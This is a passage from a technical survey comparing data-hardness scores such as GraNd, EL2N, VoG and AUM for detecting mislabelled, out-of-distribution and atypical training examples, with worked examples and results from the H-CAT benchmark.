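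The car has logits of 3 for automobile, 2 for truck and 0 for dog, which give probabilities of about 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04. If its given label is "truck", the error vector is (0.71, −0.74, 0.04) and EL2N, the length of that vector, is 1.02. EL2N is 0.39 if the label is "automobile" and 1.22 if it is "dog". If the features are (3, 4), a vector of length 5, the gradient has a length of about 5.1 for "truck", 2.0 for "automobile" and 6.1 for "dog".

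The full GraNd covers every layer. Write $\psi_k$ for the gradient of logit $k$ with respect to all the weights. The gradient of the loss is then $\sum_k (p_k-y_k)\,\psi_k$, and its squared length contains a cross term for every pair of classes. It reduces to a constant times EL2N under these assumptions:

- The vectors $\psi_k$ of different classes are roughly at right angles, which removes the cross terms.
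- They have roughly the same length for every class.
- They have roughly the same length for every example.

In the last layer, the gradients of the different classes' logits are at right angles, because each class has its own weights, and they all have length $\lVert h\rVert$, where $h$ is the example's feature vector. That length can differ between examples, so a higher EL2N doesn't always mean a longer gradient. An example with an EL2N of 0.5 and features of length 8 has a last-layer gradient of length 4, while one with an EL2N of 1 and features of length 3 has a last-layer gradient of length 3. In earlier layers all the classes share the same weights, so their gradients aren't guaranteed to be at right angles.

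Paul and colleagues cite earlier measurements in which the average logit gradients of different classes were nearly at right angles throughout training. Their own experiments suggest that EL2N becomes an accurate approximation of GraNd after a few epochs. Kirsch repeated the comparison on CIFAR-10 in two codebases and found the two scores strongly correlated once training was under way. Both results concern image networks of similar design.

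Katharopoulos and Fleuret (2018) had already used this shortcut in *Not All Samples Are Created Equal* to fill each training batch with the examples that would change the weights most. They argued that normalisation inside modern networks keeps the features at similar sizes across examples, so most of the variation in gradient length comes from the gradient at the logits. For softmax and cross-entropy that gradient is $p-y$, the vector whose length EL2N measures. They proved only an upper bound on the full gradient's length, so ranking examples by this bound may not give the same order as ranking them by the full gradient's length.

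Actual gradient lengths can fall far below such a limit. *Biased Importance Sampling for Deep Neural Network Training* (2017) compared exact gradient lengths with losses for the first 20,000 samples of training. Samples with long gradients always had high losses, but in the Penn Treebank, a text dataset, some samples with high losses had very short gradients. The paper attributes this to the network's activation function, which flattens out at both ends, so an output can be wrong while the weights behind it receive almost no gradient. EL2N would rank such samples as hard, while GraNd would rank them as easy.

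### EL2N compared with confidence

EL2N depends mainly on the probability of the given label, but also on how the network spreads the remaining probability over the other classes. Suppose a three-class network assigns the given label a probability of 0.2. If the other 0.8 is all on one class, EL2N is $\sqrt{0.8^2+0.8^2} = 1.13$. If the two other classes get 0.4 each, confidence is the same but EL2N is $\sqrt{0.8^2+0.4^2+0.4^2} = 0.98$.

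With $K$ classes and a given label of probability $p_y$, EL2N always lies between two multiples of $1-p_y$:

$$(1-p_y)\sqrt{\tfrac{K}{K-1}} \;\le\; \lVert p-y\rVert \;\le\; (1-p_y)\sqrt{2}$$

With two classes, the upper and lower limits on EL2N for a given label probability coincide, and EL2N is √2 (about 1.41) times one minus that probability. In a spam filter, for example, the two quantities rank messages identically at any one point in training. With ten classes the limits differ by a factor of 1.34, so the two quantities can rank some pairs of examples in opposite orders. A network that gives the label 0.3 and one rival 0.7 has an EL2N of 0.99, while a network that gives all ten classes 0.1 has an EL2N of 0.95. The first example has the higher EL2N even though its label has the higher probability. AUM agrees with EL2N here, since the first example's margin is negative and the second's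 is zero.

EL2N cannot exceed $\sqrt2$, or about 1.414, and the hardest examples score close to that limit. *BERT on a Data Diet* (Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues, 2022) reports EL2N scores from the pretrained language model BERT on AG's News, a set of news stories sorted by topic. The three highest were 1.4131, 1.4127 and 1.4126. One of these examples was a story about the rapper Snoop Dogg joining a college football practice, labelled "business". Because the scores are so close, the order at the very top is easily changed. If the probability of the given label falls from 0.001 to 0.0001, the loss rises from 6.9 to 9.2 but EL2N rises by only about 0.001.

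Fayyaz and colleagues also note the other difference from the confidence of Data Maps: confidence averages over the epochs of one run, while EL2N averages over runs at a fixed point in training. The choice of that point can matter more than the formula. These are the EL2N values of the four pictures labelled "truck" from the car-or-truck example, for a single run:

| Picture, labelled "truck" | After epoch 1 | After epoch 4 | Average of the four epochs |
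|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary truck | 0.57 | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| Truck from an odd angle | 1.13 | 0.14 | 0.71 |
| Car | 1.27 | 1.13 | 1.27 |
| Blurred vehicle | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

After epoch 1, the atypical truck scores almost as high as the mislabelled car, but after epoch 4 it scores almost as low as the ordinary truck. Because there are only two classes, the EL2N score in the last column is 1.41 times one minus confidence, so averaging it over epochs gives no information beyond the mean confidence already in a data map.

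### Averaging over runs

GraNd and EL2N are defined as averages over training runs. Paul and colleagues trained ten networks for each set of scores, usually computed the scores at epoch 10 or 20 of 200, and averaged them across the networks. They report that gradient lengths from early in a single run did not identify useful training data, but the averages did. They interpret this to mean that averaging removes effects specific to one set of weights and leaves a property of the dataset.

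For GraNd in untrained networks, they found a rank correlation of about 0.75 between a single run and the ten-run average. If the single run was one of the ten, as seems likely, this figure overstates how well single runs agree, and two separate runs would have a correlation of only about 0.5 with each other. Fayyaz and colleagues measured EL2N after one epoch of training BERT and found a correlation of 0.93 between one run and the average of five, and 0.97 between the average of two runs and the average of five. Both numbers are consistent with a correlation of about 0.83 between any two single runs. The higher agreement is not surprising, since all their runs began from the same pretrained weights and differed mostly in a small added layer.

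Scores averaged over five runs are still noisy. Kwok, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Difficulty and the Role of Inductive Bias*, trained 40 copies of a small image network on CIFAR-10 and compared scores averaged over one set of five runs with scores averaged over another set of five. Depending on the score, the typical example moved 1,500 to 5,000 places in the ranking, or 3% to 10% of the dataset, and 5% to 20% of examples switched between the easy half and the hard half. Scores generally varied more from run to run for hard examples than for easy ones, so the noise is worst at the end of the ranking that someone looking for mislabelled examples would inspect.

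Measuring the scores early suits their original purpose of reducing training, but they can be unreliable if measured too early. Kirsch could not replicate the usefulness of GraNd computed before any training, and traced the original result to a software bug. Paul and colleagues then corrected the result. With BERT, Fayyaz and colleagues needed about one of the usual five epochs of training to get useful EL2N scores. Before that, the examples with the highest EL2N came overwhelmingly from some classes, probably because the score mostly reflected which class the network happened to favour at the time.

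Seedat and colleagues give the formulas for GraNd and EL2N as averages over training runs, but H-CAT excludes repeated training, so it computes each score from a single run. These single-run scores are noisier and estimate a somewhat different quantity, and H-CAT's results for GraNd and EL2N apply to them. The toolkit's documentation also describes EL2N as a value at a given epoch in one place and as a value over training in another. The four pictures show that these two versions can give different rankings.

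Kirsch writes EL2N as the average of the squared length. Squaring doesn't change the ranking in a single run, but it can when lengths are averaged over several runs. Over two runs, an example with lengths of 0.2 and 1.2 has a lower average length than one with 0.75 both times (0.70 against 0.75), but a higher average square (0.74 against 0.56).

### VoG

VoG, the variance of gradients, uses the gradient of a logit with respect to the input. This gradient forms a saliency map, a grid that shows how strongly each pixel affects the logit of one class. People normally use such maps to explain a finished model's prediction. Agarwal and colleagues instead measured how much the map for one picture changes over training, in these steps:

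1. Take a saved copy of the network (a checkpoint) and choose one class, either the given label or the class that the network predicts.
2. Compute the gradient of that class's logit with respect to each of the picture's 3,072 numbers, and average over the three colours to get a 32 × 32 grid $S_t$.
3. Do the same for $K$ checkpoints and compute the average grid $\mu$.
4. Measure how far each pixel's values spread around their mean, and average the result over all $N$ pixels.
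5. Subtract the mean score of the picture's class and divide by the standard deviation of that class's scores.

Steps 3 and 4 in symbols are

$$\mu = \frac1K\sum_{t=1}^{K} S_t \qquad \text{VoG}_p = \sqrt{\frac1K}\,\sum_{t=1}^{K}(S_t-\mu)^2 \qquad \text{VoG} = \frac1N\sum_{p=1}^{N}\text{VoG}_p$$

A pixel whose gradient is 0.5 at all three checkpoints contributes zero. A pixel with gradients of 0.9, −0.3 and 0.6 has a mean of 0.4 and squared deviations that sum to 0.78, so it contributes 0.45.

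In this formula the square root covers only $1/K$, so $\text{VoG}_p$ is a variance multiplied by a constant. Seedat and colleagues put the whole sum under the root, which makes it a standard deviation. The two versions can rank pictures differently. Suppose one picture has two pixels with standard deviations of 2 and 0, and another has two pixels with standard deviations of 1.2 each. Averaging standard deviations puts the second picture higher (1.2 against 1), while averaging variances puts the first higher (2 against 1.44).

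VoG does not compare the prediction with the label. GraNd and EL2N both contain the factor $p-y$, so they shrink towards zero as the network fits an example, but a saliency map can keep changing after the prediction is right. If step 1 uses the predicted class, the label affects VoG only through training and, for training data, through the class comparison in step 5.

The argument for VoG is also looser than the argument for GraNd. Agarwal and colleagues reason that hard examples keep producing large updates, which keep changing the network's response to them, but they derive no bound. They instead support VoG with experiments in which it tracked difficulty. In an artificial task with two clusters of points, the points nearest the class boundary had the highest VoG. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the network most often misclassified the test images with the highest VoG, which tended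 to have cluttered backgrounds or unusual angles.

The relationship between VoG and error depends on the stage of training. With checkpoints from the last three epochs, images with high VoG had higher error, but with checkpoints from the first three, they had lower error. On the two CIFAR datasets, this reversal appeared only with a low learning rate of 0.001 in the early epochs. H-CAT trains at the same rate, for 10 or 20 epochs compared with the 350 that Agarwal and colleagues used on CIFAR. It always treats examples with high VoG as hard, but some of its checkpoints may come from the early stage, when high VoG marks easy examples.

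Step 5 compares each picture only with others in its class. A raw score of 0.5 in a class with mean 0.4 and standard deviation 0.1 becomes +1, while a raw score of 0.6 in a class with mean 0.7 and the same standard deviation becomes −1. This stops one difficult class from filling the top of the list, but it also removes informative differences between classes. On the CIFAR test sets, classes with higher average VoG tended to have higher error rates (correlations of 0.65 and 0.59).

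Text has no pixels, so *Sexism Detection on a Data Diet* (2024) takes the gradient with respect to the input embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside a language model, and averages over those.

Agarwal and colleagues describe VoG as very stable, with an average standard deviation of about 0.000000004 per CIFAR-10 image over ten runs. That figure alone is little evidence of a stable ranking, which depends on how the deviation compares with the gaps between neighbouring examples' scores. Kwok and colleagues made that comparison for VoG and the other scores, and found that for every score, most examples did not keep a consistent rank.

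### Computing cost

EL2N takes the least computation of the three for a single network because, like confidence, it needs only the probabilities and at most one extra pass through the data. Most of the computation goes into the repeated training runs. Training ten networks to epoch 20 takes 200 epochs, the length of one full training run in the experiments of Paul and colleagues, so the scores save computation only if several later networks are trained on the reduced dataset. Likewise, five one-epoch BERT runs take as much computation as the full five-epoch training.

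Some of those runs may already exist, because people who tune a network usually train it many times with different settings. Paul and colleagues averaged EL2N over nine such trial runs with different learning rates and amounts of weight decay (a penalty on large weights). For choosing training data, these scores worked as well as scores from networks trained with the best settings, and they took about as much additional computation as one pass through the dataset.

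Computing GraNd requires the length of each example's gradient, but a training program normally computes only the combined gradient of a whole batch. Goodfellow (2015), in *Efficient Per-Example Gradient Computations*, noted that most software could not return the separate gradients and described an efficient way to get their lengths for standard networks. Without such a method, one has to process the examples one at a time. Katharopoulos and Fleuret report that their last-layer shortcut takes less than a tenth of the computation needed for the full gradient lengths. Fayyaz and colleagues avoided most of the computation by calculating GraNd only for the classifier layer they added on top of BERT. For that layer, by the last-layer formula, GraNd equals EL2N times the length of the feature vector.

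VoG avoids the batch problem because it takes gradients with respect to each picture's own pixels, so one backward pass returns a separate map for every picture in the batch. It needs a backward pass over the whole dataset for each checkpoint. Agarwal and colleagues saved 32 checkpoints on ImageNet but found that the last three gave nearly the same ranking as all 32. If one backward pass takes as long as two forward passes, as Katharopoulos and Fleuret assume, three checkpoints take about as long as three epochs of training, or nine times as long as a single EL2N pass. Storing one 32 × 32 map for each of 50,000 CIFAR-10 pictures takes 51 million numbers, or about 200 megabytes, per checkpoint.

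## What the formulas predict for each type of hard example

Judging from the formulas, no single score can be best at finding every type of hard example. Some scores compare the network's output with the given label, so a wrong label changes them directly. Others depend only on how the network responds to the input, so an unusual image changes them but a wrong label hardly does. Confidence, mean loss and AUM are averages over epochs, so they also depend on when the network fits the label. If it fits a wrong label in the second epoch, the example scores much like a correctly labelled one.

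### Why networks usually fit wrong labels late

Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, asked whether networks fit real data by memorising examples one at a time. They trained a small network for one epoch from 100 different random starting points and counted how often it misclassified each of 1,000 examples. With real data, the network got many examples right in almost every run and others wrong in almost every run. When they replaced the inputs with random noise, the examples' error rates differed no more than chance would produce. Real examples therefore share patterns that a network learns within one epoch, and examples that fit those patterns are easy. Exceptions take longer because the network has to learn each one more or less separately.

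*Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* (Liu et al., 2020) explains why this order protects a network from wrong labels at first. In a one-layer classifier, each example pushes the weights of a class in proportion to its input times $y-p$, the label minus the predicted probability for that class. Suppose 100 of 1,000 similar cars are labelled "truck", and the network starts with a probability of 0.5 for "automobile". The cars' shared features get a net push of 900 × 0.5 − 100 × 0.5 = 400 towards "automobile", so the network starts to classify every car as an automobile, including the 100 mislabelled ones.

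As the predicted probability of "automobile" rises, the total gradient from the correctly labelled cars shrinks and the total from the mislabelled ones grows. The two balance at 0.9 (900 × 0.1 = 100 × 0.9), which is also the share of these cars labelled "automobile". After that, the network can lower its loss only by memorising details that set each mislabelled car apart. Liu and colleagues proved that a linear classifier goes through both phases on two clusters of points in a very high-dimensional space, and observed the same phases in a deep network trained on CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels flipped at random.

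*On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (Han, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives a more recent proof for a two-layer convolutional network, a simple version of the networks used for images. Every input has two parts: a signal shared by all members of its class, and random noise unique to that input. The network first fits every correctly labelled example and predicts the true class for every mislabelled one. At the end of this stage, all correctly labelled examples have a loss of at most ln 2, about 0.69, and all mislabelled ones have a loss of at least that much. With two classes, ln 2 is the loss at a probability of 0.5, so the threshold only separates examples whose label the network predicts from those whose label it doesn't. Later the network uses the noise to fit many of the wrong labels.

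The proof assumes that label flips are random and affect less than half of each class. It also assumes that every input carries its class's full signal, which excludes atypical examples. The proof supports using the loss to find random label errors among ordinary pictures, but not to tell those errors from rare, correctly labelled pictures.

In *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, Baygorrea and Gomes (2026) timed the two phases on MNIST. With 20% of the labels randomly wrong, the network predicted the true digit for 96% of the mislabelled pictures after five epochs, and it took about 18 epochs to fit half of the wrong labels. H-CAT's runs of 10 or 20 epochs might therefore end before much memorisation happens. However, its batches are eight times smaller, so it makes eight times as many weight updates per epoch, and memorisation could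 start in an earlier epoch.

Networks can also fit wrong labels slightly faster than correct ones. Liu and Lu (2026) found this in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, where they trained networks on modular arithmetic, such as adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by 113, and used the whole training set for every weight update. They attribute it to the larger push that each example in the smaller, mislabelled group receives when every update includes the whole group. The task probably matters too. Networks find the rule behind these sums long after they have fitted the training examples, so early in training no group of similar examples counteracts a wrong label.

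Liu and Lu report the same reversal on MNIST, but their evidence is weak. With 5% of the labels wrong, after the first epoch the network matched 10.9% of the wrong labels and only 2.9% of the correct ones. A random wrong label is equally likely to be any of the nine other digits, so a network that misclassifies 97.1% of the pictures would match 97.1/9 = 10.8% of the wrong labels by chance. By the second epoch it matched 46% of the correct labels and 6.5% of the wrong ones, against about 6% expected by chance. For images and small batches, as in H-CAT, it is safer to assume the usual learning order.

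### Scores that use the given label and scores that ignore it

Suppose a ten-class network has learned the shared patterns in CIFAR-10 but has not yet memorised any exceptions. The table gives invented probabilities for five pictures at this stage and the scores calculated from them. The last column is entropy, $-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$, which measures how evenly the network spreads its probability over the classes and does not depend on the given label.

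| Picture and given label | Type | Confidence | Highest other probability | Loss | Margin | EL2N | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary car, "automobile" | Easy | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 4.39 | 0.11 | 0.54 |
| Ordinary car, "frog" | Uniform error | 0.01 | 0.90 | 4.50 | −4.39 | 1.34 | 0.54 |
| Boxy car, "truck" | Instance-dependent error | 0.30 | 0.70 | 1.20 | −0.85 | 0.99 | 0.61 |
| Truck from an odd angle, "truck" | Atypical | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.92 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 1.89 |
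| Handwritten digit, "frog" | Far OOD | 0.10 | 0.10 | 2.30 | 0.00 | 0.95 | 2.30 |

The two ordinary cars have the same probabilities and differ only in their labels. Confidence, loss, margin and EL2N put them at opposite ends of the ranking, while entropy gives them the same score. Entropy ranks the digit and the odd truck as hardest because the network spreads its probability over many classes for both.

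The scores that use the label also rank these examples differently. Confidence and loss rank the digit as harder than the boxy car because the digit's label has the lower probability. Margin and EL2N rank the boxy car as harder because the network puts most of its remaining probability on one other class. AUM should therefore be slightly better than confidence at finding wrong labels, and confidence should be slightly better at finding far OOD inputs.

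Several scores fall between the two groups. VoG depends little on the given label if it is computed from the logit of the predicted class. GraNd depends on both the label and the input, since in the last layer it equals EL2N times the length of the feature vector. Data-IQ's uncertainty is 0.09 for both the ordinary car labelled "automobile" and the digit, so finding the digit requires checking confidence too.

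Baygorrea and Gomes tested scores on MNIST with 20% of the labels wrong at random. The loss averaged over the first ten epochs had an AUROC of 0.999, compared with 0.69 for entropy, which ignores the label. EL2N and loss gave almost the same ranking. The variance of the predicted probabilities also ignores the label, but it reached an AUROC of 0.97 over the first 50 epochs. That run was long enough to include memorisation, and memorising a wrong label moves the prediction from the true class to the given one. A score that ignores the label can therefore find wrong labels indirectly, but probably not in a short run.

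### Wrong labels

Because of the balance described in the example of 1,000 cars, a network that has learned only the shared patterns gives each label a probability equal to that label's share among similar pictures. Its confidence therefore measures how common the given label is among similar pictures.

Uniform errors are the easiest case. If 20% of labels are wrong and the errors are spread evenly over the nine other classes, a correct label has a probability of about 0.8 and each wrong label about 0.02. Any score that compares the network's output with the label should find these errors about equally well. The forgetting count is an exception, because H-CAT's formula gives zero to labels that the network never fits.

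Asymmetric errors are harder to find because they concentrate on fewer classes. Baygorrea and Gomes tested an extreme version in which every wrong label was the next digit, so a mislabelled 3 always became a 4. With 40% of the labels wrong, the network predicted the next digit for about 19% of the pictures after one epoch, whether or not their labels were wrong, because it had started to learn the error as a shared pattern. After correcting for chance matches, it had memorised a tenth of the wrong labels by about epoch 7, compared with epoch 12 for uniform errors at the same rate.

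With instance-dependent errors, the wrong label matches features in the picture. The boxy car looks somewhat like a truck, so the network would give "truck" a fair probability even if the car were labelled correctly. *Beyond Class-Conditional Assumption* (2020) compared instance-dependent errors with uniform ones on MNIST and CIFAR-10. At the same error rate, the networks reached higher training accuracy with instance-dependent errors, which suggests that they fit such errors more easily. They still reached their best test accuracy before memorising all the wrong labels. The networks memorised different pictures at widely different epochs, so a score averaged over epochs should find some of these errors and miss others.

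The ranking can even reverse. *Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise* defines an input as memorised when the model predicts each label for it as often as the labelling process would assign that label.

That 2021 paper also notes that a model can distinguish correct from wrong labels better when their loss distributions overlap less. Suppose annotators would label a boxy car "truck" 60% of the time. A network that matches this rate assigns "truck" a probability of 0.6 and "automobile" 0.4, so the wrong label gets the higher confidence, the lower loss and the higher margin. Every score that uses the label would rank the correctly labelled copy of this car as harder than the mislabelled one. Averaging over more epochs or networks would not help, because most training labels for such cars would be wrong.

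The forgetting count might do relatively better on instance-dependent errors than on uniform ones. *Beyond Class-Conditional Assumption* also found that the output for the true label can oscillate strongly during training, and a prediction that alternates between two classes produces forgetting events. H-CAT adds its instance-dependent errors class by class, so they should behave partly like asymmetric errors between similar classes.

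### Inputs from outside the dataset

Far OOD inputs have no true class that competes with the given label. H-CAT, for example, adds handwritten digits to CIFAR-10, and these carry all ten labels about equally often. Their white strokes on a black background make them easy to recognise as a group, but recognising the group does not help predict the label. A network that learns the shared patterns should therefore drift towards a probability of 0.1 for every class for these digits.

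Confidence should still find these inputs, because 0.1 is far below the value for an easy picture. Scores of general uncertainty, which use all the probabilities, should also do well. One of these in H-CAT, Agreement, averages the network's highest probability. Among the five pictures, it is lowest for the digit, at 0.10, and it is 0.90 for both ordinary cars. Agreement should therefore be among the better scores for far OOD inputs and among the worse ones for uniform errors.

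AUM is riskier here because a network can produce very large logits for an unfamiliar input, which would dominate the average margin. If it gives a digit a logit for "ship" that is 15 above all the others, the margin is −15 when the digit's label is "frog" and +15 when it is "ship". Training on the digits should reduce these extremes, because their conflicting labels discourage confident predictions, but the average still includes the early epochs.

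For GraNd, the prediction depends on feature length. Some evidence comes from a different setting, detecting foreign inputs after training. Igoe, Chung and colleagues (2022), in *How Useful are Gradients for OOD Detection Really?*, studied scores for this task, which use a made-up label because the inputs have none. One of them, GradNorm, measures the last layer's gradient when the target is an equal probability for every class. It is the product of the size of the feature vector and the distance between the network's prediction and that equal spread. Both factors tend to be larger for ordinary inputs, so foreign inputs tend to have smaller gradients.

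If foreign inputs also have shorter features during training, their GraNd scores would be lower, making them look easier. Suppose the digit has features of length 3 and the odd truck has features of length 5. Their last-layer gradient norms are then 0.95 × 3 = 2.85 and 0.65 × 5 = 3.25, so GraNd ranks the truck as harder, while EL2N ranks the digit as harder.

The results of Igoe and colleagues include both pairs of datasets that H-CAT uses for far OOD examples. They compared GradNorm with its output factor alone:

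| Ordinary inputs | Foreign inputs | AUROC, output factor only | AUROC, with feature size |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | MNIST | 0.928 | 0.913 |
| MNIST | CIFAR-10 | 0.974 | 0.896 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN (photographed house numbers) | 0.948 | 0.995 |
| ImageNet | Four other photo collections, average | 0.816 | 0.864 |

Feature size lowered the AUROC for both H-CAT pairs but raised it for house numbers and ImageNet. Gradients from the whole network did no better on average than gradients from the last layer alone. These results make it doubtful that GraNd will beat EL2N on H-CAT's far OOD examples, but they aren't conclusive because the networks had never trained on the OOD inputs. H-CAT's networks train on such inputs with labels attached, which can change both the features and the predictions.

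Near OOD inputs still have correct labels, so every score should be nearly ordinary for an image of a horse with light pixel noise. Under heavy noise the network spreads its probability more widely, which lowers confidence and raises entropy. Whether a score uses the label should matter little here, and the strength of the corruption probably matters more than the choice of score.

### Atypical examples

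The odd truck has a confidence of 0.40, lower than the ordinary car but higher than every other hard picture in the table. Any confidence threshold that flags the truck therefore also flags the boxy car, the digit and the car labelled "frog". Isolating atypical examples would take both an upper and a lower limit, and the range between them would also contain blurred pictures that nobody can classify and instance-dependent errors with a confidence of 0.3 or 0.4.

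Variability could help identify rare valid images that the network learns late, but the probability of the assigned label can also rise during training when that label is an instance-dependent error. H-CAT's results don't show what variability could add, because they are based mainly on confidence.

Atypical examples should be hard to detect even when no other type is present. In H-CAT's shifted pictures, a dog half out of the frame may still show enough fur and face for the network to classify it within an epoch or two. CIFAR-10 also contains naturally difficult pictures, which would rank above many of the shifted ones and count as false alarms.

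### Why all scores should weaken as hard examples approach half the data

Detection depends on hard examples being exceptions. Seedat and colleagues expect detection to get harder as the share of hard examples approaches 0.5, because they become less distinct from the rest. For wrong labels, the size of this effect depends on how the errors are spread over the classes. The table gives the confidence that a ten-class network assigns to correct and wrong labels when it has learned only the shared patterns.

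| Share of labels that are wrong | Correct label | Wrong label, errors spread over nine classes | Wrong label, all errors in one class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 30% | 0.70 | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.50 |

When all the errors go to one class, a wrong label is as common as the correct one at an error rate of 50%, and the scores can no longer separate them. Uniform errors reach that point only at 90%, but the gap between the scores of correctly labelled and mislabelled examples narrows before then, so natural differences between pictures blur the ranking more. Baygorrea and Gomes found that the AUROC of the loss over the first ten epochs fell only from 0.999 to 0.977 as the share of uniform errors rose from 20% to 80%. Over 50 epochs, which include much of the memorisation, it fell from 0.998 to 0.722.

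Atypical inputs become less atypical as their share of the training set grows. If half of all horse images are noisy, the network trains on thousands of noisy horses with the correct label and learns them as an ordinary kind of horse. The same applies to shifted and magnified images. AUROC tests this more clearly than AUPRC, whose chance level rises with the share of hard examples and could hide the resulting drop in detection.

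### Predictions by type and score

The last table shows the detection expected from the formulas and the learning order in a short run where one type of hard example makes up a small share of the data. "Strong" means an AUROC close to 1, "moderate" means clearly above chance, and "weak" means not far from 0.5. The VoG entries are the least certain, because no derivation connects VoG to any type of hardness and its direction can reverse early in training.

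| Type | Confidence, mean loss, EL2N | AUM | GraNd | Forgetting count | VoG | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mislabelled, uniform | Strong | Strong | Strong | Weak | Weak | Weak to moderate |
| Mislabelled, asymmetric | Strong, but falls as errors concentrate | Same, perhaps slightly better | Same as EL2N, with more noise | Weak | Weak | Weak to moderate |
| Mislabelled, instance-dependent | Moderate, misses convincing errors | Same, perhaps slightly better | Moderate | Weak to moderate | Weak | Weak |
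| Near OOD | Moderate, rises with corruption | Moderate | Depends on feature length | Weak to moderate | Weak to moderate | Moderate |
| Far OOD | Strong | Moderate, depends on logit scale | Depends on feature length | Weak | Unclear | Strong |
| Atypical | Weak to moderate | Weak to moderate | Weak to moderate | Weak | Weak to moderate | Weak to moderate |

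## Results on planted errors and corrupted images

H-CAT is the broadest direct test of how well hardness scores detect each type of hard example. In almost all of its runs, Seedat and colleagues planted one type of hard example at a time.

### Setup

The image experiments used CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a set of 70,000 greyscale pictures of handwritten digits, each 28 × 28 pixels. On each dataset, Seedat and colleagues trained LeNet, a small network with seven layers, and ResNet-18, which has 18 layers and "skip" connections that carry signals past some of them. They ran every setting three times with different random seeds, picking a new set of examples to make hard each time.

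Each type was tested at five shares of the training set. The largest share was 25% for far OOD and atypical images, because a kind of image that makes up half a dataset is no longer rare.

The paper reports more than 14,000 setups. Multiplying 13 scores, nine subtypes of hardness, five shares, two datasets, two networks, three seeds and two training lengths gives 14,040. Because one training run produces all 13 scores, these setups required only 1,080 runs, or 30 for each combination of subtype, dataset and network.

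Seedat and colleagues also ran a smaller set of experiments on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health and on two tables of data, Covertype (measurements of forest land) and Diabetes130US (hospital records of diabetic patients). Several radiologists had checked the X-ray labels. The code page, *Hardness Characterization Analysis Toolkit (H-CAT)* (Seedat, Imrie and van der Schaar, 2024), lists a multi-layer perceptron, a plain network without convolutions, as the model for tables.

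### Five comparison scores

Eight of the 13 scores are Data Maps, Data-IQ, AUM, mean loss, forgetting counts, GraNd, EL2N and VoG. The other five work differently and are useful for comparison.

H-CAT measures prototypicality as the cosine distance between the features that the network computes for a picture and the average features of all pictures with the same given label. Cosine distance is one minus the cosine of the angle between the two lists of features. Suppose the average car has features (1, 4), the average truck has (4, 1), and one car has (1, 3). That car's distance is 0.003 if its label is "automobile" and 0.46 if its label is "truck". Wrong labels raise the score, but so do unusual pictures with the right label.

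For agreement, H-CAT makes ten slightly different versions of the network by switching off random units, and averages the highest probability from each.

ALLSH, like agreement, does not use the given label. It compares the network's probabilities for a picture with its probabilities for an altered copy, which H-CAT makes by flipping the picture, changing its brightness, adding noise or pixelating it. The score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\sum_k p_k \ln(p_k/p'_k)$, where $p_k$ is the probability of class $k$ for the original and $p'_k$ is the probability for the copy. The divergence is zero if the probabilities stay the same, and 0.23 if those of two classes change from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.6 and 0.4.

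Cleanlab estimates how often classes are mistaken for one another and uses these estimates to flag examples whose given label differs from the estimated true one. The noise detector is a second model that learns to recognise wrong labels from a network's outputs, recorded during its training.

### How the hard examples were made

For asymmetric errors, Seedat and colleagues drew each class's error rates from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to generate random probabilities that add up to one. They also tested adjacent errors, a special case in which the wrong label is the next class number up or down. This makes sense for digits, where a 3 becomes a 2 or a 4, but CIFAR-10 numbers its classes alphabetically, so a deer becomes a cat or a dog.

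The table of instance-dependent errors in Seedat and colleagues' toolkit tutorial also has rules for MNIST. The digits 1, 2 and 9 become 7, while 3 and 8 swap, as do 5 and 6. Some of the CIFAR-10 rules are odd, since few human annotators would label a bird "truck" or a ship "horse". The digits 0 and 4 keep their labels, as do frogs and trucks in CIFAR-10.

The rules that leave a class unchanged could lower the highest AUROC any score can reach. If the benchmark runs used this table and still counted the unchanged examples as planted errors, about a fifth of the "errors" have correct labels, and no score can separate them from ordinary examples. Even a perfect detector would then reach an AUROC of only about 0.9 (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5).

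For far OOD images in MNIST, Seedat and colleagues swapped in CIFAR-10 photographs, the reverse of the digits they planted in CIFAR-10.

In tables, labels can be changed in the same way as for images, except that instance-dependent errors use the nearest class after principal component analysis, which compresses the columns into a few combined ones. Near OOD rows have noise added to their numeric columns. Far OOD rows have flipped categories, such as a man recorded as a woman, which breaks the relationships between columns. Atypical rows have extreme values in a column that predicts the label well.

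### How to read the ranks

Seedat and colleagues show the AUPRC values only as coloured heatmaps, but they print each score's mean rank, where 1 is best. Most of these ranks are in steps of 0.2, so each is probably an average over the five shares of hard examples. Ranks give only the order of the scores, so a score can rank first even if it detects hard examples barely better than chance.

Most of the ResNet-18 results leave out prototypicality, so their ranks run from 1 to 12 instead of 1 to 13. In 35 of the 36 combinations of subtype, dataset and network, Data Maps ranks one place behind Data-IQ. H-CAT scores both mainly by confidence, so most likely they tie every time and the ranking program lists Data-IQ first. The tables below therefore leave out Data Maps. They also leave out the noise detector, which never ranked near the top on images. The column headings give the dataset and then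 the network.

### Wrong labels

| Score | Uniform: MNIST, LeNet | Uniform: MNIST, ResNet | Uniform: CIFAR, LeNet | Uniform: CIFAR, ResNet | Instance: MNIST, LeNet | Instance: MNIST, ResNet | Instance: CIFAR, LeNet | Instance: CIFAR, ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUM | 1.2 | 1 | 1 | 1.6 | 3.6 | 3.4 | 5.8 | 3.8 |
| Data-IQ | 2.4 | 2 | 2 | 2.6 | 2.2 | 2.8 | 4.8 | 2.6 |
| Cleanlab | 5 | 4.5 | 4 | 4.6 | 5.4 | 2 | 4.8 | 3.6 |
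| Prototypicality | 3 | 4.3 | 5.4 | – | 1 | – | 1.8 | – |
| VoG | 6 | 6 | 5.6 | 6 | 6.6 | 4.6 | 4.8 | 4.6 |
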